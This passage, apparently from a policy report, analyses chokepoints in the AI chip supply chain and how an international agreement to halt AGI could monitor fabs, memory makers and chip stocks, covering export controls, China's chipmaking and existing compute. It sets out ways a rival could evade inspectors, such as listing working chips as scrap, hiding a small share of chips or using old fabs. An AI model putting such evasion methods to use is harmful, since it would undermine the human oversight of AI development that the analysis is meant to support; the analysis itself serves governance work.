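A fab also needs machines for depositing, etching, cleaning and measuring. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make many of them. Most of these machines have some competition, but Tokyo Electron sells nearly all the equipment that coats wafers with resist for EUV, and another Japanese company, Lasertec, is the only one selling a machine that inspects EUV masks with EUV light. Together, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States could prevent a rival from equipping a leading fab in the usual way, and any one of them could do so alone for as long as it kept blocking sales.

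TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the H100's processor, has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues. They wrote in November 2025 that most AI chips used versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process and that probably only two or three plants ran it. Inspectors could easily cover so few plants, but production is spreading. An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* expects TSMC to add 3-nanometre capacity in Taiwan and Arizona and possibly Japan, partly by converting a plant that makes 28-nanometre chips. The analyst also estimates that TSMC could get 38 of the 88 EUV machines ASML will sell in 2027.

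Samsung and Intel could partly replace TSMC. Intel was already selling processors made partly on High-NA machines by July 2026, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). A customer would have to adapt an H100 design before Intel could make it, but that could be done in a year or two. A blocker who controlled only TSMC would therefore delay a rival, but would soon have to control Samsung and Intel as well.

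China regards Taiwan as its own territory, which makes an agreement on TSMC legally awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for chips similar to one already used in nuclear arms control. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

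### Memory, packaging and assembly

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) feeds data to the processor. Manufacturers make it by thinning ordinary memory chips, stacking eight or more of them and connecting them with wires that run straight through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. Even a rival that already made ordinary memory would need several years to learn to stack it and get enough of the stacks to work. It could use slower memory instead, but its AI chips would be considerably slower. It could also design a processor that doesn't need HBM, as the US company Cerebras has done by putting a great deal of memory on the processor itself.

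In the packaging step, TSMC mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a thin slice of silicon full of fine wiring, which lets them exchange data quickly. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips, and ASE and Amkor do some of it. In 2023 Nvidia could sell more H100s than TSMC could package, so packaging was the bottleneck for the whole industry. Packaging would still be a poor chokepoint, because the wiring is coarse enough to make with old DUV machines and a competent chipmaker could probably set up its own line within a few years.

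The base beneath the package usually contains an insulating film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company. Ajinomoto has nearly all the market, but a good chemical firm could probably copy the film far sooner than anyone could copy an EUV machine.

Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States supply most of the machines that test the chips. Foxconn, Quanta and many other companies then build the tested chips into servers. A rival could assemble its own servers within months, so refusing to do it for them would achieve almost nothing. Server assembly is a good stage at which to count chips, though, because each chip has a serial number and a buyer by then.

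The table applies the four tests to each step. The replacement times are rough judgements that assume the rival has a capable electronics industry and plenty of money.

| Step | Suppliers | Main jurisdictions | Time to replace | How visible? | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia leads; several others | US | 1–3 years | Poorly; the product is a file | Good |
| EUV lithography | ASML only | Netherlands, Germany, US | 10 years or more | Very well; few, huge machines | DUV, at higher cost |
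| Other fab tools | A few firms for each tool | US, Japan, Netherlands | 3–10 years | Fairly well, but ordinary fabs buy them too | Mixed |
| Advanced logic | TSMC, about 90%; Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, US | 5 years or more | Very well; fabs are enormous | Older processes |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, US | 3–6 years | Fairly well; lines sit inside memory plants | Slower or on-chip memory |
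| Packaging | TSMC leads; ASE, Amkor, others | Taiwan, US, South Korea | 2–4 years | Fairly well | Simpler packages |
| Testing | Advantest, Teradyne | Japan, US | 2–4 years | Poorly | Slower testers |
| Server assembly | Many | Taiwan, China, US, Mexico | Months | Poorly for small batches | Excellent |

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography passes the tests best. Its main weakness is that a rival with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can expose the same layer several times to get finer lines. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced logic rank next. Controlling all three would give a blocker the important parts of a modern accelerator, at least until a rival developed replacements.

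### What would inspectors count?

Article VI of the MIRI draft would let production continue under inspection. Inspectors would track AI chips from the fab and the HBM plant through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. If inspectors couldn't monitor a plant properly, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Another article requires approval and fourteen days' notice before anyone moves AI chips.

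The main task would be bookkeeping. Suppose a fab starts 1,000 wafers with 60 processors on each and reports that 70 per cent of them work. It should pass on 42,000 good processors and 18,000 rejects. If the true figure is 71 per cent, a dishonest manager has 600 good processors listed as scrap, enough for 37 clusters of 16. Inspectors therefore have to count the rejects as well as the chips for sale. The draft treats a defective chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

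They could also compare records from different plants. At five stacks each, the 600 hidden processors would need 3,000 stacks of HBM, so the memory makers would also have to lose or misreport that many. A conspiracy within one factory wouldn't be enough unless the rival could get HBM from outside the system or use a design without it.

Arms inspectors have monitored factories before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union could inspect each other's former missile plants for thirteen years. Inspectors could stay at the gates, weigh any vehicle large enough to hold a relevant missile, and in some cases X-ray it. Chips are much easier to hide than missiles, since sixteen unpackaged H100 processors would fit in a briefcase. Scher and colleagues say chips are also harder because nobody can tell what a chip does from the outside. They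 find the IAEA a more encouraging precedent, since it monitors many kinds of nuclear material and components along a supply chain and gives builders guidelines for making their plants easier to inspect. The IAEA is a closer comparison because it also has to keep track of small quantities inside large industrial plants.

### The same fabs make phone chips

TSMC's advanced plants also make processors for phones and laptops, so a country trying to block a rival can't close them without stopping much of the electronics industry. The drafters reply that monitoring the plants would disrupt production of other chips very little, because inspectors can easily tell AI chips from the rest. A current AI chip comes with a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and has large blocks of circuitry for multiplying matrices.

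That test works for today's chips, but the drafters expect designs to change, and a rival that knew the criteria could design around them. A chip like Cerebras's already fails the HBM part of the test. Checking masks might be more reliable. Every chip design needs its own set of masks, so inspectors could register each set, examine the design behind it and record how many wafers the fab prints with it. Chip designers would hate this, since the masks contain their trade secrets.

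The draft has a bigger gap in its rules on chipmaking tools. Members may not transfer equipment for making AI chips, even to one another, unless the United States and China both agree, but they may freely sell one another equipment for making other advanced chips. The same EUV machine can print both phone processors and AI processors, so a member could import many such machines for its phone industry, then leave the agreement and switch production. The draft is stricter about tools than about chips to guard against this kind of withdrawal, but it leaves the definitions to a later annex. To close the gap, the annex would have to treat every EUV machine as equipment for AI chips.

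Companies also evaded earlier controls on tools. CoCom, the Western system for keeping technology from the Soviet bloc, covered semiconductors and other industrial goods. But in the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines suitable for making quieter submarine propellers, and Western governments found out only after the machines had arrived. EUV machines are easier to track because there are few of them and ASML's staff install them.

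### Machines already delivered

Stopping sales does not affect the machines that fabs already have, and ASML says about 95 per cent of the systems it has sold in the past thirty years are still in use. A blocker who acts now therefore faces hundreds of working EUV machines and far more DUV ones.

These machines still depend on their maker, ASML. Tin from the plasma fouls the mirror that collects the light, parts of the light source wear out, and the machine needs ASML's software to hold its settings. ASML bases engineers near its customers' plants, such as in Chandler, Arizona, to keep the machines running. A blocker with power over ASML could make it withdraw its engineers, spare parts and software updates. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would tighten the controls on tools in Chinese fabs.

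It is hard to say how quickly this would stop a fab. Its technicians know a good deal about the machines and could take parts from some to keep others running. ASML's experience with the PAS 5500, a model from the early 1990s, suggests that a determined owner might keep machines running for years. Nearly all PAS 5500s are still in use, and ASML plans to support them until at least 2035. But their electronics are obsolete and many of the engineers who understood them have retired, so even ASML has had to redesign components and reverse-engineer its own product. An EUV machine is far more complicated, and its owner would have to maintain it without help from the people who built it.

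The amount customers spend on servicing ASML's machines is a poor measure of how much they depend on that service, because much of the money buys upgrades that a fab could do without. Tom's Hardware puts ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines at €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 30 per cent. In *ASML Holding NV*, a transcript of the company's remarks on its third quarter of 2026, finance chief Roger Dassen expects €3.7 billion from installed machines in the following quarter, largely from upgrades.

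ASML says its current standard EUV model handles 37 per cent more wafers an hour than the previous one, and that it has upgraded machines already in fabs to the same standard. Upgrading 100 of the older machines by that much adds as much capacity as installing 37 more of them, with no new machines for an inspector to approve. A blocker would therefore have to control upgrades as well as sales.

ASML may also be able to stop its machines immediately. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company could disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. A rival that seized a fab would presumably disconnect it from the network, so ASML would have to disable the machines before then. Withdrawing service matters more for fabs that the coalition can't enter, because it has simpler ways to stop those it can, such as cutting off the electricity.

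### Caps on output, or no output at all?

Even if inspectors account for every new chip, a country could stock up on chips for a breakout by amassing a huge number in its declared data centres. The draft therefore lets the United States and China jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing enough to replace old chips and for modest growth.

To keep the stock of chips constant, yearly output should equal the stock divided by the life of a chip. If members had 10 million H100-equivalents that lasted five years, they could make 2 million a year. The cap would have to be in H100-equivalents, because a cap on the number of chips would let total computing power rise as chips got faster.

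Under a cap on output, a fab that could make five times its quota would still have the tools and staff to do so, and it could start running at full capacity after leaving the agreement. The finished chips might take six months to arrive, which would give the other parties some warning. To get more warning, they would also have to limit the number of EUV machines.

The drafters also considered banning new AI chips altogether, in case inspectors couldn't prevent smuggling. A ban would simplify the accounts, since any new AI chip would be illegal, and the existing stock would shrink as chips wore out. But inspectors would still have to visit the fabs to check that they had closed or were making only other chips. People would also lose the benefits of new AI chips for permitted uses. And the drafters count on access to chips and tools to persuade countries to join. If the coalition couldn't offer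 that access, outsiders would have a stronger motive to build their own supply chain.

Closing the fabs completely would do more to prevent breakout than banning only AI chips. Engineers would find other work, suppliers would go out of business, and after a few years the owners might need most of a decade to restart production. But a fab that still makes phone processors keeps its engineers in practice and its EUV machines working, so the blocker gets that long delay only if it is willing to stop phone processor production too.

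## Could a rival make its own chips, or use older factories?

A rival that can't buy from Nvidia, TSMC or SK Hynix has to make its own AI chips. China is the best test of whether anyone can. If it can't make enough, hardly any other country could, because China has money, engineers and an enormous electronics industry, and its fabs have bought many DUV machines from ASML, though never an EUV one.

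### Printing fine lines with coarse light

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines that look too coarse for the job. In a single exposure k₁ can't go below 0.25, so the best of these machines print lines no finer than 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. The finest wires in a 7-nanometre chip are about 20 nanometres wide. (The names of processes stopped matching any real dimension long ago.)

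SMIC works around this with multi-patterning, which builds one dense pattern out of several coarser ones. In the simplest version, the fab prints every other line, etches those lines into the layer below, applies fresh resist and prints the missing lines in the gaps. The second set has to land within a few nanometres of its intended position, or some wires will be too close together.

Another version avoids most of that alignment problem. The fab prints temporary lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. It then removes the lines, leaving two thin walls where each one stood. These walls become the stencil for a pattern twice as dense. Repeating the process doubles the density again. The method produces only parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them into a circuit.

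TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 by exposing some layers several times with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, then moved to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) because it was simpler. A layer that needs one EUV exposure may need three or four DUV exposures, with more etching and coating in between. A machine that exposes every layer three times finishes a third as many layers, and each extra step increases the risk of ruining the wafer.

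Defects hurt large chips most. If they fall at random, the share of good dies (a die is one piece of silicon cut from the wafer) follows a simple rule:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm². If 70 per cent of those dies worked, the same density of defects would leave only 12 per cent working at 800 mm², about the size of an H100's processor. Huawei seems to have responded by using smaller dies. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm², and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². At the same density of defects, that change would raise the share of working dies from 18 to 35 per cent.

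SMIC's transistors are also bigger. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030.

Huawei hopes to escape this limit by stacking one layer of logic on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. China can still buy most of the bonding machines this requires, because export controls don't cover them. But a stack works only if both of its dies work. At the defect rate in the example, about half the stacks of two phone processors would work, but only about 1 per cent of stacks of two 800 mm² dies would. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and doesn't plan a folded AI chip until 2030.

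### Home-made lithography machines

Multi-patterning needs immersion DUV machines, which have water under the lens. China has depended on ASML for these machines but began producing its own in 2026, as Li reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). The target is about five a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), compared with ASML's 130.

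Five machines a year might be plenty for one AGI project, though they would be a poor basis for a national chip industry. An ASML immersion machine can expose nearly 300 wafers an hour. Suppose a Chinese machine manages a tenth of that and runs half the time, and each wafer needs 60 exposures. It would finish about 2,200 wafers a year. If each wafer holds 60 large processors and 12 per cent of them work, that one machine would produce more than 15,000 working processors a year.

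EUV is much further off. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype 15-watt EUV light source. The company claims that 90 per cent of the source's parts are Chinese, and Li, in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026), put it three to five years from mass production. The sources in ASML's current machines produce roughly 500 watts. Since a dimmer source needs a longer exposure, a 15-watt machine might print seven wafers an hour instead of 220. A government that wanted only a few thousand chips could accept that speed, but it would still need the mirrors, the vacuum system and the moving stages, and would have to make them all work together.

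The Korean experts interviewed in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Ahn recalled that China had announced a DUV machine with great fanfare a few years earlier, and hadn't heard of anyone using it in mass production. But these experts are judging whether a machine would be profitable in a commercial fab, and a rival might accept one that falls well short of that.

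### Memory and total output

For now, memory holds Huawei back more than lithography does. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only just begun making HBM in quantity, and Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the best. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM. About 750,000 will use slower memory, probably similar to the kind used in phones. The rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in.

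Those 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make the equivalent of about 23 million, so Huawei's output is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range of uncertainty. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its share could stay at around 1 per cent through 2028.

CXMT is expanding fast, and may go from starting 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. On optimistic assumptions about all of China's memory makers, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

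These comparisons matter a great deal to anyone who wants American companies to stay ahead, but they are much less comforting to a blocker, for whom the absolute number of chips matters. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. Running together at half their peak speed, they could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two and a half hours.

In practice they would probably take longer, because Huawei's software is immature. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei's chips also delayed DeepSeek's next model. But software is the part of this problem that a rival can fix without new machines, and Chinese developers have a strong incentive to fix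 it. Huawei already runs a large data centre on Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, with about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### The MATCH Act

US lawmakers want to cut off more of the tools that this chipmaking depends on. As drafted in March, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would ban sales to China of all immersion DUV machines, including the least precise. It would also ban sales of the tools CXMT needs to cut and fill the vertical holes through HBM memory stacks. The same ban would apply to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Foreign companies that already own fabs in these countries could keep equipping them.

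The draft goes further for Chinese fabs that make advanced chips and for any plant connected with SMIC, CXMT or Huawei. It would bar almost any equipment containing American technology, and all servicing. It defines servicing to include repairs, software updates, training and remote advice.

Most of these machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. The draft would give such countries 150 days to adopt matching rules, with one possible extension of 90 days. After that, the US government would impose its own rules on their exports, using the American parts and technology inside the machines as its legal basis. The law would lapse after five years.

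The rule on servicing may matter most. American toolmakers already can't service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts think the machines would all stop working within a year without their makers' help. The article gives reasons to doubt this. The engineers who look after ASML's machines in China are mostly Chinese, and SMIC could hire them. Spare parts would be harder to get, but a Beijing company makes lasers that might fit, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. China is also close to the frontier in etching and deposition tools, though not in lithography. If the ASML machines did stop, ChinaTalk thinks advanced chipmaking in China might end for some years.

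Congress has already softened the provision on servicing. An amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in June would ask allies to require a licence for servicing, but would not tell them to refuse one. The version under negotiation in December would let ASML service restricted machines with American permission, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The law's pressure on SMIC would then depend on who granted permission.

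The bill is not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it, with two other chip bills, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The White House opposed all three in August, according to Semafor. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. But Senator Ruben Gallego has since called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until next year, as IO+ reported in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

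The Dutch government is lobbying hard against the bill. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such reach across borders "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Yet in June, the same week it was lobbying against the bill, the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). A blocker that depends on ASML should expect more of this resistance, because an ally may accept the general aim and still oppose a measure that puts at risk a fifth of the revenue of its most valuable company.

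### Do export controls hold a rival back or speed it up?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on tool sales to China only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. ASML makes money from those sales, so Dassen isn't neutral, but his argument has some merit. A Chinese fab has little reason to use a worse local machine if it can buy the best foreign one. If it can't, the local toolmaker gets a customer, income and a lot of practice. The same goes for chips. With Nvidia's sales to China in doubt, Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

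On the other side, Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's weakness to the controls, which limit both the number of chips it can make and the speed of each one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should stay because Huawei can't catch Nvidia. China had also been spending heavily on its chip industry since at least 2014, long before the main controls began in 2022, so some of the progress that people now blame on the controls would have happened anyway.

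Both effects are probably real, in different parts of the supply chain. Chinese firms were already fairly good at etching and deposition but lacked customers, which the controls gave them. EUV takes decades of accumulated skill, so extra demand helps much less there. HBM seems to lie in between.

The forecasts also disagree less than they appear to. The consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* expects China's AI chips to stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030. China could be independent in 2028 and still make only 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even that would be a problem for anyone trying to block China, because nobody abroad could cut off the supply any more.

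A blocker should be wary of controls that hinder a rival for years without stopping it. The United States and its allies withheld EUV machines from China but kept selling it immersion DUV machines, which gave SMIC both a reason to master multi-patterning and the equipment to do it. If the blocker expects to need a complete cut-off later, there is a case for imposing it suddenly, while the rival still depends on imports.

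### Chips from a 2017 factory

A rival with modest needs could avoid the difficulty of making 7-nanometre chips. Nvidia launched its V100 accelerator in 2017, and TSMC made it on a 12-nanometre process without EUV. The table compares eight V100s with one H100, using Nvidia's specifications for the highest-power versions.

| | One H100 | Eight V100s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed, operations per second | 989 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
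| Power | 700 watts | 2,400 watts |
| Memory | 80 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 7.2 TB/s |
| Stacks of HBM | 5 | 32 |

Eight V100s therefore match one H100 but draw about 3.4 times the power. If the rival trains with 8-bit numbers, the H100 runs twice as fast, but the V100's matrix circuits can't handle them. Matching one H100 would then take sixteen V100s and nearly seven times the power.

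OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so such chips can train a large language model. A cluster of 10,000 V100s running at half speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days. The chips would draw 3 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory. If half the dies worked, the rival would need only about 330 wafers to make all 10,000 chips.

The old chips are far less useful if AGI takes a giant training run. The same cluster would need fifty years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. A million V100s could do it in six months, but they would draw 300 megawatts before cooling, and a site like that is very hard to hide. Splitting the work among so many slow chips would also leave more of them idle while others finish.

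A blocker who thinks AGI might need only a modest amount of computation would therefore have to control older factories as well as those that use EUV. TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC have all made chips of roughly the V100's generation, in Asia, the United States and Europe. Those plants now mostly make parts for cars, radios and cheap phones, and inspectors would have to check that they weren't also making a few hundred wafers of AI chips.

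Limiting the supply of high-bandwidth memory looks like a natural way to stop such a project, but it would be much more likely to stop a small country than China. Old chips need more of this memory for the same speed, and a cluster of 10,000 V100s would take 40,000 stacks. That is only about 4 per cent of the Chinese-made stacks that will go into Huawei's chips in 2026.

A clever designer might do without HBM. The version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory still moves 1.6 terabytes a second, nearly twice as much as a V100 with HBM from 2017. Ordinary memory has improved so much that a rival could combine it with an old manufacturing process and make a better-balanced chip than the V100. Google's first TPU, from 2015, shows the limits of this approach. It used a 28-nanometre process and ordinary memory of the time, and it could run models but not train them. About 22 of these TPUs match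 an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but each has only a hundredth of the H100's memory bandwidth.

The rival would also need a chip design, software for it and fast links between the chips. A stolen V100 design would save some of that work. Without one, a competent team might need two or three years, and a patient government could easily wait that long.

### How long would rebuilding take?

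If the blocker went beyond export controls and had the supply chain dismantled, the MIRI drafters guess that rebuilding it would take a decade or more. The history of lithography supports that guess. China's best-known lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, was founded in 2002, but China began making immersion DUV machines only in 2026. For most of those years it could buy foreign parts, hire foreign engineers and study ASML's machines in its own fabs. CXMT, founded in 2016, still lags in HBM.

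A country rebuilding after a halt would have some advantages over these pioneers. It would know which approach works, and have patents, textbooks and perhaps a few retired engineers. It could also work on lithography, memory and packaging at the same time, so the total time would be closer to that of the longest job than to the sum of all three. Capable AI models, if the halt left any running, might help with the engineering. But the country would have no suppliers. China's toolmakers still use foreign components, whereas a rebuilder would have to make its own lasers, lenses and pure chemicals before it could make chipmaking machines.

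The answer depends most on what the blocker actually dismantles. The times in this table are rough judgements for a large industrial country.

| What the blocker dismantles | What the rival could make straight away | Time to return to H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip production only | Phone processors on the same machines | 1–2 years |
| EUV machines and the fabs that use them | 7- to 12-nanometre chips, including V100-class accelerators | 10 years or more at H100 efficiency |
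| Immersion DUV machines as well | Processors like those of 2007 | 15 years or more |

The ten-year delay in the middle row applies only if the rival insists on chips as good as the H100. A rival willing to use V100s would hardly have to wait, because the machines that make them would still exist. To delay a patient rival by a decade, the blocker would have to scrap the immersion machines too. That would also stop production of most modern electronics, and it is hard to imagine governments agreeing to it.

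### Countries that refuse to join

A blocker can take apart the supply chain only if it has power over it. Some countries would presumably stay outside any agreement, and people often object that these countries would build superintelligence while everyone else held back. MIRI replies that a coalition can contain them if it holds the advanced chips, the fabs and access to cloud computing. Outsiders couldn't buy chips or the machines to make them, or rent computing time in the coalition's data centres. If the United States, China and their close allies all belonged, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

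That is largely right for hardware. Every company that has made V100-class chips in volume is based in the United States, China, Taiwan or South Korea, and an outsider would struggle to make even these old chips. Russia is a large country with good engineers and a strong motive, yet its leading chipmaker, Mikron, works mostly at 90 nanometres and above. The first lithography machine developed in Russia prints features of 350 nanometres, a standard from the mid-1990s.

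However, the argument depends on China joining the agreement. China already makes hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year, so if the United States and its allies acted without it, withholding chipmaking tools would only slow it down. According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI computing power made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, so an agreement between the two would cover most of it from the start.

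MIRI's proposal combines scarcity with incentives and penalties. Countries that joined would get supervised use of the coalition's computers, and poor members would get help paying for inspections. Countries that stayed out would face sanctions and bans on their AI services. Members would also have to stop their own citizens from funding, teaching or working for a forbidden project abroad, since a few good researchers could make a large difference to a small programme. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would use cyberattacks, and then seize or disable its hardware.

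MIRI admits that research outside the coalition might eventually reduce the computing power AGI needs so much that the chip shortage no longer matters, but expects this to take a country with few chips many years. That seems reasonable unless Byrnes is right that AGI needs little hardware.

MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as precedents. Sabotage has repeatedly set back Iran's nuclear programme. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb three years later and has kept its arsenal despite some of the harshest sanctions ever imposed. The world has lived with that failure because a country with a few dozen warheads can be deterred. MIRI thinks a single uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, so by its reasoning the coalition would have to do better than the nuclear powers did, and the projects it would have to stop may be much smaller than a uranium plant.

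## If production stopped, would existing chips be enough?

If every fab closed, existing accelerators would keep running, and a tiny fraction of them could train a model beyond the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The effect of halting production therefore depends on how many chips already exist and how long they last.

### The size of the stock

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI chip capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate given in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the roughly 16 million sold by autumn 2025 would rise to a little over 40 million by autumn 2026.

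The table shows what a rival could do with 1% of the chip stock at each date if those chips ran at half their peak 8-bit speed. The first row is the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023.

| Date | Sold so far, H100-equivalents | One per cent of that | FLOP it could perform in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million | 16,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| End of 2024 | 6.7 million | 67,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
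| End of 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Autumn 2026 | 40 million | 400,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |

In 2024, and again in 2025, chipmakers sold more computing power than in all earlier years combined. Growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter grew sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, though customers may just be waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If a blocker waits a year to halt production, it will probably face more than twice as many chips.

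### Counting chips from company accounts

Nobody has counted these chips individually. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's total by dividing the company's AI hardware revenue among the models on sale, then dividing each model's share by its estimated price. According to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives fairly close figures of 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

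The other makers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI uses Broadcom's revenue from AI chips to estimate that Google spent around $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. It then divides that spending by prices of about $2,700 to $12,000 a chip to estimate how many chips Google bought. Most of the estimates for individual chips could be wrong by half in either direction.

These estimates have been wrong by more than that. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026 Amazon's own figures led it to cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. A Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's speed, so the correction removed some 730,000 H100-equivalents from the world total, more than all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025. A blocker searching for the last 1 per cent couldn't use such sales estimates to decide when to stop.

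The total also omits gaming cards and the accelerators of Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, which Epoch AI thinks add up to less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power. It still includes chips that have failed or been scrapped, but this makes little difference so far because so many chips were sold in the past two years.

Some of the chips sold have not yet been installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it takes six. On those assumptions, between 4 and 8 million were in warehouses, on lorries or in half-built server halls, where a survey of working data centres would miss them.

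### What a hidden 1 per cent could do

Take the January figure of 15 million and suppose that a rival keeps a hundredth of it, or 150,000 H100-equivalents. At half of peak speed for a year, they would perform

150,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is 4,700 times the draft's limit, enough for one forbidden training run about every two hours. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take eleven weeks.

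This assumes that one rival holds all the hidden chips and has wired them together. If a thousand owners each hid 150 chips, none would have close to this much computing power. The chips would draw about 100 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with cooling and the rest of the building, so they would be hard to hide in one place.

Still, 1 per cent is a plausible share. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its central figure of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of everything sold by then. Evading American export controls is much easier than hiding chips from a worldwide search in which China took part. But the smugglers moved several times as many chips as the rival in this example would need, and did so for profit, without a government ordering them to.

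A small share of existing chips can matter more than most of the new supply. Finding the last 1% of existing chips would take more chips from a rival than shutting down all of Huawei's production with Chinese memory, which is about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. The shutdown would also have enormous political consequences for the blocker. Existing chips are ready to use, while a new wafer takes months to make.

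No search could recover every chip. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside declared sites, which is about one millionth of the 15 million. A halt on production can keep a rival from amassing a giant cluster only if inspectors find nearly all the existing chips, and even then the rival could have a small one.

### How long do the chips last?

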